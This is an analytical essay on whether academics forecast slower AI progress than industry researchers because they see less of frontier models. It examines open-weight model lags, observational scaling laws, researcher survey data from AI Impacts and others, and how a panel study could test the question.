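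The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other, so "four months behind" may sound closer than it is. The lag measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's level, and the best closed models may be well ahead of that by now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction with a different index. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model scored 60.

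The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. An academic who judged the frontier by open-weight models alone would therefore be about three to seven months out of date.

Many academics cannot run the largest open-weight models on their own hardware. Moonshot's Kimi models have about a trillion parameters, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, while four H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory in total. A group with the typical four GPUs would have to compress the model heavily, rent a larger machine or choose a smaller model. Open weights also come with little information about training. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, an average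 of 30 out of 100 for transparency.

### Open training projects

Some developers publish nearly everything about how they train a model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases the training data and code for its OLMo family of language models, along with copies of the models saved at many points during training. Marin, a project led from Stanford, also publishes its experiments as they happen, including the ones that fail. Another example is Apertus, which Swiss universities trained on the public supercomputer Alps.

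The largest OLMo and Marin models of 2025 have 32 billion parameters and trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion. The 6*ND* rule gives their training compute, and Epoch AI's estimates give the rest:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 32 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Weights, data and code |
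| Marin, 32 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Weights, data, code and records of experiments |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Weights, code and the recipe for the data |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Weights |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Use only |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | Use only |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | Use only |

These projects let outsiders study why a model behaves as it does. A researcher can search OLMo's training data for the questions in a benchmark, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-5, or test saved copies of the model to see when during training an ability appeared. A well-equipped university could also train such a model itself. Princeton's 300 H100s, running at 40% of peak performance, could train one the size of the largest OLMo in about four months.

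But the models are small by current standards. On these estimates, Grok 4 took about 80 times as much compute as Apertus and 400 times as much as OLMo or Marin, so anything that appears only at Grok 4's scale will not show up in the smaller models.

Compute explains only some of the differences between models, though. Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter as much compute as GPT-4 and scores 22 points higher on Epoch AI's index, presumably because data and methods improved in the nearly three years between them. It also took slightly less compute than Apertus, so in principle a public project on that scale has enough to train a model as good as Kimi K2.5, even allowing for failed runs and later training that the estimate may leave out. But such a project cannot get Moonshot's data or the full details of how Moonshot trained the model.

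### Learning from other people's models

Academics can also study scale without training any models. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) does this using around 100 public models. A conventional scaling law needs a series of models that differ only in size, but public models also differ in their data and design. The paper uses a two-stage method to account for these differences.

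It first reduces each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few numbers that capture most of the variation. Three numbers were enough for about 97% of it, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. Within a family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama, these numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

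Here $S_m$ is the capability of model *m*, $C_m$ is its training compute, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ belong to its family *f*. Two families can therefore turn compute into capability with different efficiency. The second stage connects capability to success on a harder task:

$$P_m \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha)$$

*P* is the share of tasks the model completes, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps *P* between 0 and 1. The fit determines α and β. When the expression in brackets is −4, the model completes about 2% of the tasks. At −2 it completes 12%, and at 0 it completes half. As with the ten-digit answers, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump.

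Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. This let them predict several abilities that others had called emergent. They could also use scores on simpler benchmarks to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks.

This is an easy way to fix part of the exposure problem, since anyone with a table of benchmark scores can use it. But the first equation needs each model's training compute, which frontier developers mostly keep secret. The second needs only scores, so it still works for closed models, but scores are misleading if the test questions were in a model's training data. The public models also aren't a random sample, so the method is better at showing which abilities are correlated than at showing what caused them.

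### Access through a company

Some academics get closer to the frontier by working with a company, as several of Khatri's colleagues did at Meta. They may see data, failed runs and unreleased models, though often they cannot publish all of it. Competition between companies can also limit these collaborations. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered to have him write the paper on its Navier–Stokes result but would not include Alpöge, because he worked for a rival.

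Companies also give academics free access to their models. On July 29, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which will give 100,000 researchers free use of its most advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, through 2027. Each researcher can invite four collaborators, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that the programme starts with 10,000 users at a limited number of universities and belongs to a $250 million initiative. Only part of that money goes to this programme, so it amounts to less than $2,500 per researcher.

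In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI says that the benefits of frontier AI should not be concentrated in a few companies. Free access will help people whose universities could not pay for the best subscriptions, and it will let many more academics in other sciences see how capable current models are. But the weights stay closed, and the announced terms don't include access to training data, failed experiments or unreleased models, so researchers can learn no more from a free account than from a paid one about why Sol Pro is better than its predecessor.

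Credits for a company's programming interface are more useful for systematic testing, because they let a researcher run thousands of questions automatically. Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 companies disclosed a procedure for giving credits to outside researchers: Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and Writer. OpenAI earned no point for this, although R&D World reports that it has a programme that provides such credits.

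### How much exposure is missing

Academics can learn nearly as much as company staff about what current models can do. They are at most a few months behind if they use each new model when it is released, rather than only reading about it. Professors whose views of AI are based on a two-year-old model are much further behind because they haven't tried newer ones, and a larger cluster would not fix that.

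A few months can still matter when progress is fast. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Prediction markets had given an AI less than a 20% chance of winning gold by the end of the year, under slightly stricter rules. In June the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time. OpenAI's researchers had better information than Tao or the markets, and it pointed towards faster progress. But people remember this example because it was surprising, and the insiders' bad news of late 2024 pointed towards slower progress.

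Delay alone cannot explain a large difference in forecasts. If academics learned everything insiders know, but four months later, and reasoned about it in the same way, their forecasts would be about four months out of date. To be wrong by decades, they would have to be missing something that a model's release does not make clear.

Academics are probably at the greatest disadvantage in knowing why frontier models improve. People at a frontier developer may know how much of the latest improvement came from compute, how many attempts failed, and whether the next training run is still following the expected curve. Academics can measure the improvement but have to infer its source from small experiments, open projects and comparisons between public models. They will expect progress to slow too soon if they attribute gains that came mostly from compute to clever but unrepeatable tricks, and too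 late if they extrapolate from the growth of compute when the gains came from such tricks.

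## Do academics forecast slower progress than industry researchers?

Academics may forecast slightly slower progress, but the survey evidence is inconclusive. In the clearest published comparison of forecast dates, academics expected human-level AI to take 9% or 19% longer than industry researchers did, depending on the statistical model. The same data are compatible with both no difference and a gap of decades. The exposure explanation is mainly about people who train frontier models, and none of the main surveys separates them from other respondents.

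### The comparison of dates

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers who had published in 2018 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The team contacted 2,652 researchers in September 2019 and received 524 responses, some of them in March 2020 after the team corrected a technical error. Many respondents skipped the forecasting questions, so the analysis of forecast dates covers 289 people.

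The survey asked about human-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2060.

To see who gave earlier or later dates, the researchers worked out how many years each person expected to pass before the chance reached 50%. They then ran regressions on the logarithm of that number. Using the logarithm turns differences into proportions. If *b* is the coefficient for working in academia, and *T* is the expected time, then

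$$\frac{T_{\text{academic}}}{T_{\text{industry}}} = e^{b}$$

for two people who are alike in everything else the model includes. With a standard error of *s*, the 95% interval for this ratio runs from $e^{b-1.96s}$ to $e^{b+1.96s}$. The two models that include workplace give these results:

| What the model adjusts for | Coefficient (standard error) | Academics' expected time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
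| Citations, conference and familiarity with AI safety | 0.087 (0.174) | 9% longer | 22% shorter to 53% longer |
| The same, plus gender, career length, region of first degree, question wording and expected impact of AI | 0.176 (0.177) | 19% longer | 16% shorter to 69% longer |

Suppose an industry researcher in 2019 expected human-level AI in 40 years, or 2059. The fuller model's best estimate for a similar academic is 48 years, or 2067, but the interval runs from 2053 to 2086.

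Neither coefficient is statistically significant, but this does not show that the sectors agree. The intervals are consistent with academics forecasting anything from 50% slower progress than industry researchers to slightly faster progress. The two models agree on the direction of the difference, but they use the same respondents, so this agreement is not independent confirmation.

The intervals are wide because researchers disagree widely. If about three quarters of the respondents were academics, a standard error of this size implies that at least a third of individual answers were longer or shorter than the typical one by more than a factor of three. Knowing where someone works would help very little in predicting the date they give.

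Zhang and colleagues warn that they tested many predictors at once, and that none of their significant results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known series of surveys. For the 2023 survey, it emailed people who had published the year before in any of six leading AI venues and offered them $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%). Of these, 1,714 gave usable forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

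Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions, and averaged the curves:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(t;\,k_i,\theta_i)$$

Here *F* is the probability that respondent *i* gives to HLMI arriving within *t* years, and $k_i$ and $\theta_i$ set the shape and scale of that person's curve. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which may differ from the date a typical respondent would name. If half of a group were sure HLMI would arrive within ten years and the other half were sure it would take over a century, the average would stay at 50% for the ninety years in between. In a divided group, a small change in who responds could therefore shift the date by many years.

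The paper's appendix breaks down the HLMI dates by region of first degree, time in the field and citations, but not by sector. It does give some indirect evidence from a random sample of 369 respondents. The researchers looked up public information about them, including employer, and checked whether it was related to their views on HLMI. Most of the factors had no significant association. The only difference in dates that the paper reports is that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

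Whether respondents worked in academia or industry therefore probably made no significant difference to their forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2023, but the test was weak. It covered only about 230 people, fewer than in the 2019 survey, if those in the random sample were as likely as other respondents to give an HLMI forecast. The small sample also weakens the finding that citations and time in the field made no significant difference.

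The appendix does compare the sectors on how good or bad HLMI would be. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These are the median answers (the columns need not add up to 100%, because each median is separate):

| Long-run outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
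| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were a little more hopeful about good outcomes and no less worried about the worst ones. The median answer was 5% in both sectors on separate questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The 2.75-point difference at the top of the table may not mean much, because people usually answer in multiples of five or ten, so the median can jump if only a few respondents answer differently.

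Academics are not especially pessimistic in absolute terms either. The paper cites a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors in which 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. But views about outcomes are weak evidence of how soon academics expect progress.

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, researchers answered it in December 2024, over 18 months before publication. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents as a whole gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. The group warns that its sample probably contains too few people from frontier developers, which publish less and less in the venues where it looked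 for respondents.

### Other groups of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, is better suited to comparing types of expert, because it recruits industry professionals as a separate group alongside computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. In its first rounds of questions, in 2025, the institute found no systematic differences between these groups' forecasts. This is some of the best evidence against a large gap between sectors, but it doesn't cleanly compare universities with companies, and many of the "industry professionals" have never seen a frontier training run.

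The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is less useful here because its industry group is very small and it collected the dates respondents preferred rather than the dates they expected.

People outside both sectors have given earlier dates than either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites Metaculus, a forecasting website where anyone can make predictions. In 2023, the website's median date for general AI was 2039, eight years earlier than the AI researchers' date for HLMI. By 2025, it had moved up to 2031. Metaculus defines general AI differently from HLMI, which may explain much of the gap. Still, most of its users presumably know less about companies' unpublished results than a typical conference author does, and this did not lead them to expect slow progress.

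### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts also asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. HLMI applies the same standard to every task. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do all tasks should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Yet in 2023 the combined forecast for a 50% chance of full automation was 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI.

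The researchers say they do not know why. The questions differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about whether the machines could do the work.

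Another effect concerns the form of the question. One group had to say in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. Another had to give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 or 40 years. Both describe the same kind of belief, but people who supplied the years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and people who supplied the probabilities reached it after 34. Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2019. Their coefficient for this effect, −0.570, works out as a time 43% shorter for people who supplied the years. (The paper says 57%, apparently because it reads the coefficient directly as a percentage.)

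The effects of wording are large beside the estimated effect of sector:

| Comparison | Survey year | Difference in time to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Academia or industry | 2019 | 9% or 19% longer in academia (not significant) |
| Respondents supply years or probabilities | 2019 | 43% shorter with years |
| Respondents supply years or probabilities | 2023 | 17 years or 34 years |
| First degree in Asia or elsewhere | 2023 | 11 years earlier for Asia |
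| All tasks or all occupations | 2023 | 24 years or 93 years |
| All tasks or all occupations | 2024 | 18 years or 74 years |

In 2023, AI Impacts also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking people how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Someone who had seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years was implicitly predicting that the whole distance would take 20. Extrapolating each answer linearly gave a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and makes the 93 years for full automation look even stranger.

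Differences in question wording make comparisons between surveys almost worthless. Professors' answers about occupations would differ from engineers' answers about tasks by about 70 years, even if the two groups believed exactly the same things. Within a survey, wording does not bias the comparison between sectors as long as academics and industry researchers receive the different versions in the same proportions.

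The size of these effects also suggests that most researchers work out a date only when asked, and that the question influences the date they give. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive.

### Who answers, and who counts as industry

Academics are more likely than industry researchers to answer these surveys. To check for bias, AI Impacts compared random samples of people who did and did not respond in 2023. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate. Zhang and colleagues also found that their respondents were more often academics, and had lower productivity and citation scores, than non-respondents.

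Having too many academics among the respondents has little effect on the overall date. Suppose that 30% of the people who did not respond in 2023 worked in industry. The industry share would then be about 18% among respondents and 28% among everyone invited. If academics' forecasts are 19% longer, as in the fuller 2019 model, their overrepresentation would lengthen a 24-year forecast by about five months.

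The more serious problem is that the industry group probably includes few of the people who train frontier models, because all these samples come from lists of published papers.

A survey could miss a small group of frontier researchers with very different views. For example, one in ten industry respondents might train frontier models and expect human-level AI in half the time academics do, while the other nine forecast exactly as academics do. Academics' forecasts would then be only 7% longer than industry's, averaged on the logarithmic scale of the 2019 regression. That difference is close to the 9% from the simpler model and far too small for a survey of 289 people to distinguish from zero. With the same mix of respondents, a survey would need about 14,000 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

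The exposure explanation predicts this pattern, so the surveys cannot refute it by finding that the two sectors' forecasts are close. They don't support it either, because they would give the same result if frontier staff agreed with everyone else. Surveying a few hundred employees of frontier developers would be more informative than surveying another ten thousand conference authors.

### Do academics doubt scaling more?

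Surveys about scaling have found more scepticism than surveys about dates, but they rarely compare academics with industry researchers. The best-known result, which Barfield cited, comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76% of its 475 respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI. Barfield presumably treats this figure as the academic view because most respondents were academics. But it also includes company researchers, and showing that academics are more doubtful would require separate figures for the two groups.

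The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language, whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field this century, but on average they guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. Answers were only weakly correlated with whether respondents worked in a university or a company.

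The Metasurvey took place a few months before ChatGPT's release, and its 327 respondents were about 5% of the 6,323 people it aimed to represent. Its statement about scaling is also strong, so a person could expect scaling to bring enormous progress and still disagree that it would solve practically every important problem.

Another 2025 survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked 303 researchers from several fields whether current language systems are intelligent, and 29% thought so. The answers depend as much on how respondents define "intelligent" as on what they think of the systems. We can't infer from them when the other 71% expect machines to do most human work.

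AI researchers generally think compute matters. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked them how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They estimated that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, ahead of less funding, less data, fewer researchers or slower progress in algorithms. Industry was under-represented in the sample. The survey team suspects that some respondents misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered that progress would not have slowed at all or would have stopped entirely.

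A small recent poll shows that researchers can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon. The Romanian technology site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online from October 1 to 9, 2026. Asked what AGI would take, 52.4% said a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said they were enough. Yet 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years.

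Those figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that AGI is already here or will be within five years. Some may have been thinking of a breakthrough that has already happened. Others may expect one soon, which is not unreasonable in a field with so many people and so much money.

Playtech's poll was open to anyone who had published or contributed to AI research, including company staff, although Playtech presents it as a view of how the expectations of AI companies differ from those of part of the scientific community. With 103 respondents, each percentage could be off by up to ten points by chance, even if the sample were random. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is far easier to achieve than HLMI, so comparing its dates with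 AI Impacts' 2042 cannot show that researchers have become more optimistic.

### The dates that company leaders give

The impression that companies expect much faster progress comes largely from their leaders. In early 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, talked about AGI in five to ten years. AI Impacts' date of 2042, based on answers researchers gave only a few months earlier, looks very late by comparison.

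Part of that gap comes from comparing different kinds of dates. Amodei's 2026 is the near end of a range ("as early as"), while 2042 is the year by which the surveyed researchers give HLMI an even chance. A fairer match for 2026 is the year by which they give it a 10% chance, which was 2027 in the 2023 survey. Amodei's own even-odds date may not have been much later than 2026, but we cannot infer it from "as early as."

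Another part of the difference comes from definitions. Amodei describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works through a computer. HLMI has to do every task more cheaply than people can, including physical ones. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years. Someone could share Amodei's expectations for software and still forecast HLMI around 2040 because of physical tasks such as wiring.

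Even if they answered identical questions, a handful of leaders would not be a representative sample of the people who work at frontier developers. Survey organisers know whom they invited, so they can check how those who answered differ from those who did not, but nobody can do this for public statements. Leaders choose when to speak and how to define their terms, journalists choose which remarks to repeat, and an employee who expects AGI in 2050 has little reason to say so publicly.

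Hand-picked examples can just as easily suggest that academics expect faster progress than industry researchers. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, predicted AI more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, doubted that language models would lead there. But Hinton had worked part-time at Google for a decade until that spring, and LeCun was also a professor at New York University, so it isn't clear which sector each of them represents.

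## Do forecasts change when researchers see more of what large models can do?

AI researchers gave much earlier dates after ChatGPT's release, so what they see of large models probably affects their forecasts. This doesn't show that academics give later dates because they see less. Showing that would require measuring exposure to large models and forecasts in the same people, which neither AI Impacts nor Zhang and colleagues did in their surveys.

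### What a proper test would need

A good test would ask each researcher when they expect HLMI and what they know about large models. It would need to ask specifically which models they have used and how recently, whether they have worked on a large training run, and whether they have heard about unpublished results.

Asking once would show whether the more exposed researchers give earlier dates, but not why. Someone who already expects fast progress is more likely to try every new model, or to join the company that makes it. The survey therefore has to return to the same people after some of them have gained exposure and others haven't. A simple model for the answers is

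$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta E_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the logarithm of the number of years person *i* expects to wait for HLMI when asked at time *t*, and $E_{it}$ is that person's exposure. The term $\alpha_i$ covers the person's fixed traits, such as temperament, $\delta_t$ covers what everyone learns between the two surveys, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is random error. If the exposure explanation is right, β should be negative.

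Suppose two groups of academics both expect HLMI in 40 years, and one group then gets access to a company's unreleased models. A year later, that group expects HLMI in 30 years and the other expects it in 36. Both groups saw the year's public news, which accounts for the drop from 40 to 36. Access accounts for the further drop from 36 to 30, which shortens the expected wait by about 17%.

Ideally, a study would assign access to large models at random. Comparing people's forecasts before and after they move to a frontier developer would be easier but less convincing, because new employees also gain new colleagues and a financial stake in the company.

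OpenAI's free accounts for academics could help show whether access to models changes researchers' forecasts. Because the programme is expanding in stages, someone could survey early and late recipients before and after the first group gets access. The comparison would be fair if OpenAI chose the first universities for reasons unrelated to their researchers' forecasts. But it would only test the effect of using released models. To test the effect of unpublished results, a company would have to brief a random selection of outside researchers in confidence.

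Surveying the same people twice also means that fewer people are needed. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.3 on the logarithmic scale. With that much variation, a one-off comparison of two equal groups needs about 1,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 19% difference. If each person's two answers have a correlation of 0.8, comparing how much the two groups' answers changed needs only about 700. Nobody knows the true correlation, and a lower one would reduce the advantage.

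### The shift after ChatGPT

The AI Impacts surveys come closest to a before-and-after measurement for the field as a whole. These are the years by which respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 survey closed in August of that year, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and the next one took place in October 2023. The 13-year shift in HLMI forecasts between the two surveys is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a *p*-value of .0001 for the shift among respondents who were asked to give years for set probabilities.

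For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted only researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and for its 2023 survey it added four other venues. The change probably matters little, because the HLMI dates that researchers from the old and new venues gave in 2023 differed by only about three months.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had earlier forecasts in the second survey and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year. This is partly because a task that people expect in five years can't move 13 years closer, as HLMI did. But the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance also moved only from 2029 to 2027. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' views of the distant future more than of the next few years.

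Over a longer period, the task forecasts don't clearly show researchers becoming more optimistic as they see progress. AI Impacts compared its 2023 forecasts for 18 tasks with those from its 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for 2019 and found that 13 of 18 had moved earlier. The two studies combine individual answers differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

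The average forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, even though OpenAI and Hoffmann et al. published scaling laws in that period that any academic could read. The date then moved 13 years in little more than one year, after the release of a product that anyone could try. If exposure caused the later shift, using a model seems to have affected forecasts more than being able to read about scaling. That makes it less likely that academics' main problem is a lack of access to loss curves.

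Besides ChatGPT's release, the preprint of the same paper lists other changes, namely GPT-4, Google's Bard, the first two versions of Claude and two widely signed letters about AI safety. Researchers may have revised their dates because of what the models could do, or because respected colleagues had started to sound alarmed. AI Impacts also asked respondents whether progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it. The share who said yes rose only from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, while the forecast shifted by 13 years, so many respondents were probably reacting to events outside their own specialties.

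### What a shared shift says about a gap

Suppose that before ChatGPT, academics expected HLMI in 48 years and industry researchers expected it in 40. If both groups then cut their forecasts by 35%, academics would expect it in about 31 years and industry researchers in 26. Both groups would have responded to ChatGPT, but academics' forecasts would still be 20% longer. In the equation above, $\delta_t$ accounts for a shift like this, so the shift doesn't help us estimate β.

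If the exposure explanation is right and company staff already knew what a model could do, its release should change academics' forecasts more than the staff's, and the forecast gap should narrow. Suppose the two groups agree until January, when a result from an unreleased model persuades company staff to move their forecasts ten years earlier. If the model is released in May, a survey in March would find a ten-year gap, and a survey in June might find none. But if the staff were working with an even better model by then, a new gap would open.

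A release therefore may not narrow the gap permanently. The most informative time to survey frontier staff is just before a major release. Surveying the same people again a few months later could then show whether outsiders had caught up.

The existing surveys don't settle whether a gap between academics' and industry researchers' forecasts has closed or never existed. In 2019, academics forecast somewhat later dates, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither the 2023 AI Impacts survey nor the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel later found a clear difference. The surveys also differed in their questions and respondents. AI Impacts could provide a better check by publishing HLMI dates by sector for each of its surveys, though those dates would not isolate the staff of frontier developers.

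### The same people, three years apart

Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave usable answers that the team could match to their earlier ones. As far as the researchers knew, this was the first time anyone had asked the same people again to forecast AI progress.

The 49 researchers were given the same definition of HLMI both times. Their combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. Language models had improved considerably in the meantime, so under a simple version of the exposure explanation, the wait should have become shorter.

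The observed change of 24% is not statistically significant, but the sample was too small for that to mean much. Even if people's answers in the two years had a correlation of 0.8, a group of 49 would have a good chance of revealing a change only if it was about 39% or more. The recontact also came before the first paper on language-model scaling laws, so most of the 49 had seen little of what scale could do.

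The larger group of new respondents forecast HLMI by 2060, while the 2016 sample's answers gave 2058 when Zhang and colleagues combined them in the same way. The new respondents were given an easier definition of HLMI. Some forecasts for individual tasks changed much more. Researchers in 2016 gave AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2059, and those in 2019 said 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transformers may be the reason. The forecast for an AI performing well in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier.

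In 2019, respondents' forecasts for tasks such as writing a bestseller or winning the Putnam competition showed no significant correlation with their forecasts for human-level AI. Showing academics an impressive model could therefore change their minds about what AI will do next without changing when they expect human-level AI.

In autumn 2019, the recontacted researchers' colleagues gave AI an even chance of matching human players across a set of Atari games by 2024. In March 2020, five or six months later, DeepMind announced a system that did so. People at DeepMind could presumably have given a better forecast than outsiders.

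But outsiders did not underestimate progress in general. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the milestones would arrive by the start of 2022, and two did. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and one arrived. Neither difference is significant, and the numbers are small. Still, they give some reason to doubt the exposure explanation, which requires that the results academics cannot see are usually better than academics would guess.

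### Stand-ins for exposure

Without a direct measure of exposure, we can look for a proxy in the surveys, and the most obvious one is how often a researcher uses AI. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024, drawn from the same list of authors that AI Impacts had used the year before. Of these, 503 rated their own use of generative AI, and the team included the ratings in exploratory regressions on the survey's main questions.

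But the forecasts in that survey are about when AI will have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. A researcher could use a model all day, expect it to outperform her within five years, and still think it feels nothing. Frequency of use is also a crude measure of how much someone knows about what the best models can do. Someone who corrects emails with a free chatbot every day may know less than a colleague who spends one afternoon a month testing the newest model on hard problems. And people who expect rapid progress may use AI more because of that expectation.

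Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 825 members of the American public. The median date for a 50% chance of AI having subjective experience was 2050 for both the public and the AI researchers, although the researchers knew far more about how AI works. A comparison that included other versions of the question also found no significant difference. Dreksler and colleagues note that earlier studies have generally found that the public expects human-level AI and similar milestones sooner than technical experts do. Like the users of Metaculus, the public did not give late dates despite having seen little of what large models can do.

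Another possible stand-in is how much thought people have given to the subject. AI Impacts asked about this, but the published comparisons cover views on whether HLMI will be good or bad, not when it will arrive. They also appear to contain a mistake. In one table in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social impacts gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In another, the median for people who had thought more is 5%. If the two tables group people the same way, they can't both be right, because at least half of a group with a median of 5% must have answered 5% or less.

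Even with correct figures, how much people have thought about AI doesn't measure how much they have seen of what large models can do. A philosopher can think about superhuman machines for years without using a model. The paper also warns that people may think more about AI because they are already worried about it.

Most respondents to the 2022 survey of natural language researchers were not persuaded that scaling would be enough to solve their field's problems, even though their field is close to language models, where most of the scaling results come from. However, the survey had no comparison group from other branches of AI, and it took place before ChatGPT.

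Researchers on the same topic can also work with models of very different sizes. One language model researcher may fine-tune a small model on a single machine, while another sees every result from a frontier run. AI Impacts asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, so it could at least compare HLMI dates by area, but its published breakdowns do not include this comparison.

Dreksler and colleagues recommend that future studies survey the researchers who develop frontier systems and follow the same people over time. Zhang and colleagues recommend larger groups and longer periods. Either study could have come closer to testing whether seeing more of what large models can do changes forecasts by adding a few questions about which models people had used and what they knew about the companies' results.

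### LEAP and the surprises of 2026

LEAP is better designed to detect changes in forecasts because it surveys a standing panel of experts in successive rounds. The panel also had a clear surprise to respond to in 2026. Within weeks of the April survey opening, METR's chart showed more than four fifths of the increase in task length that the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

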